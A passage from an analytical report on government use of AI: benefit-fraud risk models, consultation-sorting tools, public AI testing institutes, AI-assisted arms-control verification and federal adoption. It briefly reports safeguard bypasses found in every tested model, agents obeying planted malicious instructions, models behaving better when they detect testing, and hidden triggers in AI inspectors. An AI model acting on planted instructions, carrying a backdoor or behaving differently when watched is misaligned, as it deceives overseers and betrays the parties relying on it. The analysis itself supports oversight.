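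Most of the obstacles Miskell describes are legal. A Treasury service called Do Not Pay lets agencies check whether a payee is dead, ineligible or using an invalid bank account. In fiscal 2024, only 4 per cent of federal programmes had completed the legal steps to use all of its databases. Adding a database could take a year or more, partly because agencies interpreted the law differently. The Treasury has cut that to a few months by simplifying the process, without AI. It still wants Congress to let it check payees against more tax and social security records. It has proposed a system that would let it check only specific facts about a person's tax data, such as whether a tax number belongs to the payee.

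Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had only one machine-learning model in large-scale use in 2025. It checks requests for advances, which people can ask for while they wait for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The department made 1.4 million such advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) explains that the model refers the riskiest requests to staff, together with a randomly chosen control group. Staff don't see a risk score and don't know that a model made the referral, so they can't simply agree with it. Comparing the two groups shows that the model is about three times as good as random selection at finding risky requests.

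However, the model has directly saved little money. Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, told Parliament that in three years staff had rejected about 7,000 requests flagged by the model, directly saving less than £5 million. Civil Service World's *Fraud and error* contrasts an estimate of £4.4 million for the model with £581 million from a programme in which staff reviewed 1.15 million existing claims. The programme had about 6,000 staff by March 2025. It saved about £505 per claim reviewed, before deducting the reviewers' pay.

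A model aimed at those claims could be worth far more. The UK National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20 per cent of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, below the 24 per cent the department had expected. It estimates total overpayments that year at £9.5 billion. The department had four more models in development or testing.

The advances model also makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. It referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but staff were no more likely to reject requests from non-UK nationals. For some age groups, it made more referrals and was right less often. The department plans to retrain the model and considers the concern about discrimination minimal, partly because a person makes every decision. But age was the only legally protected characteristic it could test, because too few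 claimants had answered questions about the others. Margetts is more cautious about giving individuals risk scores, since it is unclear what a score of 65 per cent, for example, means for a particular person.

### Consultations, permits and claims

The clearest evidence on speed comes from public consultations, in which a government asks for comments on a proposal and officials sort the answers by theme. In Britain, sorting the answers by hand can take months and cost up to £100,000. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* puts the cost of around 500 consultations a year at about £20 million.

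The UK government's tool Consult uses AI to identify themes in consultation responses and assign each response to them. The journalist Elizabeth Greenberg reported that it sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then took 22 hours to check the results. If that was their total working time, they averaged less than two seconds per response, so they must have relied heavily on samples.

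Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups on 83 per cent of responses, while the groups agreed with each other on only 55 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable, because Consult had two chances to match. If a third group of experts agreed with each of the first two on 55 per cent of responses, and all three agreed on 35 per cent, the third group would match at least one of the others on 75 per cent. On those assumptions, Consult's advantage over a human team would be 8 percentage points, rather than the 28 that the published figures seem to show.

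French, Ryall and colleagues (2026) evaluated the tool on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. It had an F1 score of 0.76 out of 1, which combines precision (how many of the themes it assigned were right) with recall (how many of the right themes it found). Reviewers left the tool's themes unchanged for 60 per cent of responses, and its overall ranking of themes was nearly identical to theirs.

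Mistakes about individual responses can cancel out in a ranking, so Consult is good at showing what most people think, but it may miss a legal flaw that only one response in 50,000 points out. Reviewers who start from the tool's answer may also accept themes they wouldn't have chosen themselves. To account for this, a UK government evaluation of a second tool, CAT, compared it with human analysis both when the analysts could see its output and when they couldn't. The evaluation found CAT accurate and considerably more efficient.

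In the water case, the review led the government to decide to abolish Ofwat, the industry's regulator. That requires an Act of Parliament, and sorting tools won't help Parliament pass one much faster.

The evidence on permits is weaker. In June 2025 the UK government announced Extract, a tool that turns old planning documents and maps into digital records. The government said Extract took about three minutes to process a record that would take one to two hours by hand. That could clear a backlog of paper records, but councils in England normally have eight weeks to decide a small planning application, during which they consult neighbours and weigh objections. Saving an hour or two does little to speed up a decision unless the council was waiting for the paperwork.

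Fraud checks can delay honest applicants' benefit claims. The DWP found that people flagged by the advances model and then approved by staff waited a median of one day longer than people approved automatically. The delay is modest, but someone asking for an advance may have no other money.

### Public bodies that test AI

Some governments have also built offices to monitor AI itself. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency, and the European Commission has the EU AI Office. These offices are unusual regulators because they have to understand new models at about the time developers release them.

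The British institute tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, whether they can carry out long tasks on their own, and how easily users can get round their safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said it had tested more than 30 advanced models and found a way past the safeguards of every system it examined. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek found that software agents running on the most secure of them were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on the American models tested to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

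Testing AI models already depends on AI. AISI wrote and published a program called Inspect, which can give a model thousands of tasks, let it use tools such as a command line, and have another model grade the answers. Human experts concentrate on designing the tests and examining surprising results. Automation lets a small office run far more tests than its staff could grade by hand, but the grading model can be wrong, and a model may behave better if it detects that it is being tested.

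By 2025 AISI had more than 100 technical staff, and the EU AI Office had roughly that many employees in total. The largest developers employ thousands. Developers can also examine a model throughout its training and have access to its data and earlier versions, whereas an outside tester often gets a nearly finished model for a few weeks or less. DeepSeek was an exception because it publishes its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so CAISI could run them on its own computers.

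The British and American offices have relied mainly on voluntary agreements for access to models before release. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets the Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines, with enforcement starting in August 2026. Legal access would be of limited use without people who know what to look for, so the EU office needs to recruit the same scarce specialists as the other two. Better testing tools should help all three offices, but a developer with the same tools and more staff will usually still know its own model better.

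### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, was meant to recover overpaid benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported each fortnight. If the two didn't match, the person had to prove they owed nothing.

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for undeclared income among benefit recipients by averaging their annual earnings across fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no earnings. Their average would be A$1,000 a fortnight, so they would appear to have A$13,000 of undeclared income. Automation raised the number of interventions from about 20,000 a year, when officials checked such cases individually, to about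 20,000 a week. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this use of averages didn't fit the law, and a royal commission later condemned the scheme as crude, cruel and illegal.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. A family could have to repay the whole benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a small mistake, because officials and courts read the law as allowing either the full benefit or none. From 2013 the authority also used a risk model to choose applications for manual review. According to *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty International's 2021 report on the affair, the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and the officials who reviewed flagged applications got no explanation for the high scores. The Dutch data protection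 authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Neither system resembled a frontier model. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and a current language model could easily explain why an annual average is a poor guide to income in a particular fortnight. But the government's own lawyers had already given a warning, so a more capable system might not have prevented the failure. In the Dutch case, a perfectly fair model would still have sent families to officials who demanded far too much money back. It is hard to infer from these cases how often current AI would make such errors, but they are good evidence that automation can spread a bad policy faster than appeals can correct it.

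The Dutch model is more relevant to the risk-ranking systems now in use because it was itself a risk-ranking system. The DWP's disparity for non-UK nationals looks uncomfortably similar, but the department measured and published it, and keeps the risk score from the staff who make the decisions. Many agencies document less than the DWP does. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact AI systems in use at US federal agencies lacked some of the required information about risk management.

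### What before-and-after figures cannot establish

Many public claims about these tools compare totals from before and after their introduction. The DWP says its advances model contributed to a fall of more than half in advances fraud. It estimated this fraud at £20–85 million for 2021–22 and £0–60 million for 2024–25. These ranges overlap, so fraud could have risen, for example from £20 million to £60 million. The DWP also introduced other controls in the same period, and Schofield says the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure the true rate.

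Totals can also make effective checks look ineffective. GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026), from the audit office of the US Congress, reports that federal agencies' estimated improper payments rose by $24 billion to $186 billion in fiscal 2025, while the Treasury was expanding its checks. The checks may still have worked, since the total could have risen further without them. A tool that deters fraudsters also catches fewer of them, so a fall in the number caught may mean the tool is working.

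A comparison group solves much of this, and the EPA, the Indian tax department and Senegal's tax authority all had one. Agencies could keep one permanently by choosing a few cases at random, which would also produce records from places the model would not have selected. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 inspections a year and finds serious violations at 40 per cent of the sites selected by its model and 10 per cent of sites picked at random. If it made 50 of those inspections at random sites, it would find serious violations at about 385 sites instead of 400.

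## Verifying agreements with AI

A tax office or an environmental agency can use the law to enter a building and the courts to act on what it finds. A state checking on a rival can do neither. It can observe from outside or spy, but otherwise it gets only the access the rival has agreed to. Better inspection tools therefore help only if they make the rival more willing to grant access or the inspecting state less dependent on it.

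### Why states miss deals that would benefit both

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight, given the losses war causes. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each. Each has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 10 in the fighting whatever the outcome. War is then worth 40 to each side, so both would do better with any split that gave each more than 40.

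One reason they may not find such a split is that each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a motive to lie about them. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, and conceded little in talks over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately. The Japanese couldn't correct the Russians by telling them this, since a weak state would have said the same. Explaining how they planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

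The other reason is that neither side can be sure the other will keep to a deal. In the invented example, suppose that whoever attacks first has a 65 per cent chance of winning. A surprise attack is now worth 55, so each state needs at least 55 of the 100 to leave the other alone, and no split can give both that much. Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare, and that a first-strike advantage more often only leaves less room for agreement. A declining state may also fight because a rising rival can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argued that researchers had put too much weight on private information, which explains long wars poorly, and too little on commitment.

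Their disagreement matters for AI because a tool that helps two governments agree on their relative strength addresses the information problem but does little about broken promises. Verification helps with those only if it exposes a breach early enough for the other side to respond.

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Inspectors who visit a shipyard to count battleships will also see whatever else the yard is building. Most proposals for using AI in arms control are meant to ease this conflict by providing more assurance of compliance with less access.

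### Satellite images and trade records

Satellites can photograph a country without its permission. An AI system can compare images of every large building in a region, pick out those with suspicious features, and check them against building permits, electricity records and sales of specialised equipment. Analysts then look at the few sites that seem suspicious for several reasons.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how well verification would work for an agreement that limited AI development by controlling the chips it needs. In a test they cite, software that classified satellite images found every data centre in the sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly enough for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It missed all four smaller ones. Large data centres have cooling towers that are unusual on buildings of that size. But a centre with 1,000 chips can use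 the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

Records of chip purchases reveal more in some ways. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings. It covered only large facilities and used public sources, so an intelligence agency could probably do better. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for, enough for a hundred centres of the smallest size the satellite test could detect. New chips are easier to track than existing ones, because TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones and only three firms make the memory they need.

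These results are for facilities that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tried might conceal 10,000 chips or even 100,000, though the larger number would be difficult. They also expect verification to get harder, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to build a dangerous system.

Better analysis can also make states less willing to be monitored. An article in War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and foreign policy, points out that AI that finds more violations also infers more about everything else in the data. A government might accept overflights that let a rival count its data centres, but refuse them once AI could use the same pictures to work out how its air force operates.

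### When most alarms are false

A monitoring system that finds every violator is of limited use if it also flags thousands of innocent sites. Suppose a treaty covers 10,000 sites, five of which violate it. The system detects 95 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent sites. On average, it raises 4.75 correct alarms and 99.95 false ones, so only about 4.5 per cent of alarms are real.

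No government could accuse a rival on those odds. If the alarms were the only evidence, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent for even half of them to be real. But the list is very useful if inspectors can check it. Inspectors who visited the flagged sites would on average find nearly all the violations, while those who visited 105 sites at random would probably find none.

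A cheap second check improves this further. Suppose analysts order new images of each flagged site and compare them with the site's electricity use. Suppose also that this check again catches 95 per cent of real violations but wrongly confirms only 5 per cent of false alarms.

| Stage | Sites in violation | Innocent sites | Share in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 5 | 9,995 | 0.05% |
| After AI screening | 4.75 | 99.95 | 4.5% |
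| After the second check | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |

If a site visit costs $100,000, visiting every site would cost $1 billion, while visiting only the 105 or so flagged by the AI would cost about $10.5 million. A second check of the flagged sites, at $1,000 each, would reduce the visits to about ten and the total cost to about $1.1 million. The reduction in visits may matter more than the money saved, since a government that might refuse 105 visits could perhaps tolerate ten.

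The second check has to rely on different evidence, though. A cold-storage warehouse has heavy cooling equipment and uses power day and night, so it could look like a violation in both the images and the electricity records. Each check also misses some real violators. The chance that all five are still on the list is 77 per cent after the first check and 60 per cent after the second. That might be enough to deter a state from building a secret site, but not enough if a single hidden site would be decisive.

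This is much easier when inspectors already have access, as they do under nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, keeps cameras in nuclear plants and has worked on machine learning to select footage for inspectors to review. If the software wrongly flags an hour in which nothing moved, an inspector can watch the recording and dismiss the alarm in a few minutes, without accusing anyone.

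### AI inspectors

Some violations can't be seen from outside. Checking whether a laboratory is designing a banned weapon means reading its files, and a human inspector who read them would remember what they contained. An AI inspector could read the files, report only whether the laboratory had broken the agreement, and then be erased.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI model could inspect one party's private data and give the other party only an agreed answer. The two parties first agree on a model, the exact question it will answer, the data it may read and the answers it may give, such as "yes" or "no". They run the model on a machine with no outside connection, and the inspected party loads its data. A separate program blocks any output that isn't on the agreed list. Afterwards they cut the power, which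 wipes the memory. In the paper's example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customer data unsafely, and the company wants to keep its code secret. The model reads the code, and both parties learn only the answer.

Restricting the answers to yes or no limits what a rival can learn, but only if the number of questions is also limited. Each answer can at best halve the possibilities, so 20 well-chosen questions are enough to pick out one of a million locations. A rival who could ask a new question every day would soon learn a great deal, even if each question looked harmless.

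Much of this existed only on paper in early 2025. In a small test, Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether a network was coloured so that no two connected points matched, and it was right only 35 per cent of the time. Current models are much better and can write a program to check the answer, so that result is a poor guide to what an inspector could do now.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a working prototype of a similar system. It ran small language models inside secure enclaves, areas of a processor that keep their contents encrypted and can produce a signed record of which program is running. The models answered questions about private documents, and a second model checked each answer for leaks. On one task, protection cut the share of hostile prompts that extracted sensitive details from between 57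 and 100 per cent to 3 per cent or less, and the answers were nearly as good as before. The leak check took about nine seconds, whereas purely cryptographic methods can take minutes to produce a single word.

These were ordinary reading-comprehension questions, and the researchers told the system in advance which details were sensitive. Weapons designers may not be able to list everything a rival could learn from their files. Even a leak rate of 1 per cent is high for military secrets, because a hundred independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of extracting something. Allowing only yes-or-no answers would reduce that risk but make the inspector less useful in ambiguous cases.

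### Structured transparency

An AI inspector is one form of structured transparency, which reveals the answer to an agreed question while keeping the underlying information private. Structured transparency doesn't depend on AI. The 2026 paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes equipment that inspectors used under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty to tell types of missile apart by the neutrons they gave off. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, where they X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile and could ignore smaller ones. Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

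Limits on AI development are harder to check in this way, because the same chips can train a banned model or a permitted one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) break the task into two parts in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Inspectors have to confirm that a state's declared work is what the state claims it is, and that the state isn't doing other large-scale work in secret.

For declared work, a developer could record what its chips did and give the inspectors sealed copies of the records. The inspectors would choose a few stretches of the work, rerun them on a small cluster of computers guarded by both sides, and check whether the results matched. They would also use power meters to check whether the declared work accounted for all the electricity the chips had used. The inspecting government would learn only whether everything matched. Sampling can keep the amount of computing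 needed for these checks fairly small. If a developer had falsified 1 per cent of the stretches, checking 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one falsified stretch.

Baker and colleagues think that this kind of monitoring could eventually give states real confidence, but that a determined state could probably evade it until engineers solve several open problems. For example, the state could design code and data that pass a partial re-run while hiding what the full run did. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need much less preparation, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to these methods.

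Most of these checks use meters and ordinary software. AI becomes more important when someone has to interpret documents, as with proposals to restrict AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such limits, but leaves open which research should be restricted. An AI inspector could in principle read a laboratory's notes without passing on its ideas. But it couldn't settle whether a technique that made models both safer and more capable was allowed unless the parties had already decided how to treat such techniques.

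Forethought also hopes that structured transparency could detect people building very destructive weapons without the loss of privacy that surveillance normally involves. This would monitor citizens who had never agreed to it, so their privacy would depend on who chose the questions the system could answer.

### Negotiation tools

Verification helps enforce terms, but the parties have to agree on them first. In the proposals by 80,000 Hours and Forethought, each government would privately tell an AI system what it wanted and what it could give up. The system would simulate a very large number of possible deals and propose a few that every party should prefer to no agreement. Forethought adds in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* that a secure system could use information too sensitive to disclose in negotiations.

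AI could clearly help in complicated negotiations. Two states that disagree on 30 points, each with two options, have more than a billion possible packages, and human negotiators will examine very few of them. A system given both sides' priorities might find a package that suits both, for example when one side cares mostly about inspections and the other about timing.

It is much less clear that the tool would solve Fearon's information problem, because governments can lie to it. Suppose one state would accept a limit of 40 missiles or more, and the other a limit of 60 or fewer. Any limit from 40 to 60 would suit both. But the first might claim that it needs at least 55, and the second that it can't go above 45, each hoping to move the result in its favour, and the tool would then find no deal. Keeping the answers confidential doesn't remove the motive to lie, since they still affect what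 the tool proposes.

An AI inspector might help by checking some of those claims against evidence. In 1904, it could have read Japan's war plans and told the Russians only that the odds were about even. Even that might have revealed too much, because Japan's chances depended on attacking quickly and Russia could have prepared if warned. It is even harder to verify how much a government is willing to suffer over an issue, because there may be no document that records it.

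These tools remain proposals, at least for disputes between major powers. They also require caution despite their helpful purpose, because a small group could use better coordination to take power from everyone else.

### Why a rival should trust the inspector

Suppose the United States offers China an AI inspector that will read American files and report any violation. China would have to consider whether the model's makers trained it to overlook violations in certain circumstances. Carl Shulman worries about hidden triggers of this kind in AI advisers, and one would be especially easy to use here because the Americans could put the code word in their own files.

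Both governments could use a published model that their experts have examined. This would make a hidden trigger harder to include, though not impossible. But as Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge, an inspected state with a copy of the model could test it in private until it found a way of writing its files that produced the wrong answer. The parties could reduce this risk by approving several models and choosing one at random on the day of the inspection.

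Alternatively, each government could bring its own model, and both models would read the same evidence. If they disagreed, people would investigate. China would then not need to trust the American model, and the Americans could limit what the Chinese model revealed by allowing it to answer only yes or no. A government could still build a model that always reported a violation, to force more inspections. Testing both models beforehand on invented cases with known answers would expose such crude cheating, but perhaps not a bias that appeared only in real inspections.

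Countries may find it harder to agree on the hardware than on the model. Duddu and He's prototype works only if everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer, and their examples, Intel and Nvidia, are both American. The chip's signature proves that the approved program is running on a genuine chip, but a Chinese official would worry that the genuine chip contained an American back door. The prototype also isn't designed to stop attacks that infer secrets from signs such as a machine's power use. In decades of arms-control talks, the US and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust.

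Several proposals are meant to avoid the need for that agreement. Shumailov and colleagues suggest comparing X-ray images of the chip with its blueprints, and enclosing the machine in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Baker and colleagues propose monitoring existing chips from outside, using separate devices that both sides have examined. The parties could also build a hundred identical machines and let the suspicious side take some apart before choosing another at random for the inspection. If the other side had sabotaged only one machine, that machine would have a 1 per cent chance of being used. Random choice would not protect against an unrecognised flaw in the shared design.

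I find these replies fairly convincing where a wrong answer or a small leak would be tolerable, but much less so for nuclear secrets. Governments could start with a modest task, such as confirming that a company ran an agreed safety test, and learn from the failures.

Even a completely trustworthy AI inspector can judge only the evidence it receives. A state that handed over false files, or kept its banned work in another building, would get a clean report. Koopmanschap and Barten found that eight proposals for international AI agreements focused more on controlling known facilities than on finding hidden ones. An AI inspector could not find hidden facilities by itself either, so it would need support from satellites, sensors and people willing to talk.

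Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more optimistic because physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. For example, inspectors don't need a perfect chip if they can walk through the data centre. But such access reveals more to the rival, and Coe and Vaynman think this is what usually prevents arms control. Better technology would reduce how much access a government had to grant, and great political will could make up for poor technology.

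### How much cheaper monitoring could achieve

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives some idea of what better monitoring might be worth. It models a pause in AI development between two rival countries, one six months behind the other. The pause can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs less than each country gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed development would catch up and the less time its rival would have to respond. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start, but less than six after two years.

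| Cost of monitoring | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Twice the baseline | Not at all |
| Baseline | 18.9 months |
| Half the baseline | 31.8 months |

These durations depend on assumed payoffs and a particular scenario, so the direction of the effect is more credible than the number of months. The result supports the hope that AI could make agreements possible by making them cheaper to check. But one proposal Gan considers is for a five-year pause, and halving the cost of monitoring would sustain a pause for little more than half that time. Countries closer to each other in capability would have even less time to respond to cheating.

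Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the secrets a country reveals by allowing it. An AI inspector is meant to protect those secrets, so if it worked, its benefit could be larger than Gan's model implies.

### The will to agree and to enforce

In Gan's model, the two countries may still race even when monitoring is cheap enough for a pause, because each races if it expects the other to. Verification makes cooperation possible, but the governments still have to choose it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the same point about nuclear weapons. Both sides have to be open to making an agreement before it is useful to ask how to enforce one.

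The American and Chinese statements on AI in the autumn of 2026 are a good test of how much of the problem is technical. At the White House in September, Xi Jinping called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Donald Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). But they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, and Xi again urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

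The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But neither government has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

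An AI inspector could do little to verify a commitment to keep humans involved in military decisions, because there are no agreed terms for it to check. The two governments would first have to decide which decisions count as military, and whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation after two seconds is "involved". Even with agreed terms, compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can measure the neutrons that a nuclear missile gives off, but a military could falsify its records of who approved a strike, or switch off the human approval step when a war began.

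These statements don't prove that the obstacle is purely political. Leaders may avoid precise commitments partly because they doubt that the other side would keep them, a doubt that better verification would ease. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) argues for investing early in verification because it could reduce the costs and security worries that make agreements unattractive. The case is plausible, but nothing in the autumn statements suggests that the US and China were close to a binding limit on AI and lacked only better verification. If Trump objects to the limits themselves, proof that China was complying wouldn't change his mind.

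A government also has to act when it finds a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify the response, and Gan assumes that the injured country would resume development once doing so was worth the risk. In practice, officials might dispute the evidence or prefer to avoid a crisis. Opponents of an agreement could also use any remaining doubt to demand more intrusive checks, as the War on the Rocks article warns, until the other side refused.

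A history of successful inspections doesn't keep a state in an agreement either. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes how the US and Russia renewed New START, their treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, shortly before it was due to expire. Russia later suspended its participation, claiming that the United States had broken the terms. An AI inspector might have helped establish whether that was true, but it couldn't have made Russia keep participating.

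## How fast governments adopt AI

A government can adopt AI in its own offices without another country's consent, whereas an AI arms inspector needs the consent of two rival states. The pace of adoption is partly documented. US federal agencies, other than the Defense Department and the intelligence services, have to list their uses of AI every year, and the lists have grown fast. However, they are a much weaker guide to how much of the government's work AI now does.

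### What the federal inventory counts

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees federal agencies, combines agencies' lists of their AI uses into one inventory. In April 2026, Brookings counted more than 3,600 uses for 2025, which was 69 per cent more than in 2024 and five times the 710 in 2023. Five large agencies (Health and Human Services, NASA, Veterans Affairs, Energy and Justice) had just over half of them. Agencies with more than 15,000 staff listed 211 uses each on average, while those with fewer than 1,000 listed five. Of the projects whose stage was known, nearly 60 per cent were pilots or hadn't yet reached deployment.

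Official counts of AI uses in US federal agencies rose by either 105 or 69 per cent from 2024 to 2025, depending on which 2024 total is used. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the higher rate, based on a rise from 1,757 uses to 3,611 at 56 agencies. The 1,757 uses were those listed by 37 agencies in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) on 17 December 2024, one day after the deadline, with late submissions still to come. Smith's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) gives a later 2024 total of 2,133, which produces the lower rate. The lower rate is better because it compares two fuller lists.

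Brookings also found documented uses at 41 agencies, not 56. The reporting rules probably explain the difference. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies report 20 common uses, such as drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code, on a separate form. An agency that used AI only for these could make a submission without adding anything to the main list.

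The same rules make the total an odd measure of adoption. The 3,611 entries might not include a chatbot that thousands of employees use to draft letters, yet some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R as separate uses, occasionally more than once. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman attributes the rise to changes in reporting, mainly the inclusion of research projects, rather than to any major change in the agency's work. Excluding NASA from both years lowers the growth rate from 69 to 51 per cent.

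Many of the listed uses aren't in service. About 9 per cent had been retired, and Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 as deployed or piloted. Together with the Brookings figure for pilots and unfinished projects, these figures suggest that a third or slightly less were in full operation.

Even a perfect count of AI uses would be a poor measure of their effect. An agency with 50 pilots may handle fewer cases with AI than an agency with one system that screens every payment. HHS, the health department, noted that the uses on its 2024 list vary in size. Only 104 of the 271 were in operation. OMB's form has a field for the benefits an agency expects from each use but no field for the actual benefits.

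The US Government Accountability Office reported in July 2025 that 11 federal agencies had increased their uses of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from 32 to 282 in a year. Their total AI uses rose from 571 to 1,110 over the same period. Generative AI was therefore spreading much faster than AI overall, though from a low base.

### Other governments, and firms

Figures from other countries often cover a single pilot, so they are hard to compare with the American list. Britain's Copilot pilot in 2024 covered 20,000 people, about 4 per cent of its civil service. Australia's pilot covered about 3 per cent of its federal public service.

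South Korea's science ministry has set up an in-house team, AI Sapiens, to build AI agents for officials instead of buying them from outside. According to Global Government Forum, the team has already deployed a tool that analyses AI news from other countries, and relevant agencies get the results every morning. The ministry also hopes to automate more routine work, such as budget tables and travel claims.

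How governments compare with firms depends on how demanding the measure of AI adoption is. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, published by Forethought in April 2025, Lizka Vaintrob cites a McKinsey survey in which 78 per cent of organisations used AI in at least one business function by late 2024. A single use is enough to meet that measure, and Pahlka (2024), a specialist in government technology at the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, points out that the Postal Service has used a form of AI to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s. Only 16 per cent of organisations in the survey used AI in five or more functions, so many firms were also at an early stage.

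Vaintrob's other comparisons are less favourable to government. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. Adoption within the government was also uneven. The Defense Department, which the civilian inventory leaves out, accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts.

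Access to chatbots has improved a lot since then. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, told a conference in April 2026 that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. But Brookings found that federal advertisements for technical jobs mentioning AI rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024 and then fell. From the start of 2025 to March 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. So the government may have caught up on access to basic tools but fallen further behind on recruiting people who can build or oversee more ambitious ones.

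### Why adoption takes so long

A team at a US agency that wanted to use AI to sort appeals against benefit decisions would first need money. Agencies start preparing a budget about a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, so work on the budget for the year that began in October 2026 started around April 2025. The team would have had to guess then which tools would exist and what they would cost, and it could still be spending the money in September 2027.

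The Technology Modernization Fund, a central fund for such projects, is more flexible and has supported more than 60 of them. But applicants have to write detailed multi-year plans and usually have to repay the money. The fund's authorisation also recently lapsed for two months.

The team then has to buy the tool and get it approved. Federal contracting rules govern the purchase, the FedRAMP programme vets cloud services, and the agency has to grant an "authority to operate" after a security assessment. The assessment covers the system as it was on one date, and a major change typically requires a new one. This process suits software that changes every few years better than AI, whose makers may replace the model several times during one contract. The checks help protect sensitive data, such as the medical records and bank details that benefit appeals can contain.

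Pahlka argues that rules become stricter as they pass down a hierarchy, and calls this the "cascade of rigidity". For example, US information-security law gives agencies a menu of about 300 controls. A competent team should be able to choose the ones that matter for its system, but teams routinely have to implement all of them, which can add months or even years to a project. This also leaves them less time for testing, so the software may end up less secure.

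Few of the managers who sign off a government AI launch can judge which controls matter. A compliance officer who lets a team skip some of them risks blame if anything goes wrong and gains nothing if the launch goes well. Everyone must approve a launch, so if ten people each had an independent 90 per cent chance of approving it, it would have only a 35 per cent chance of going ahead.

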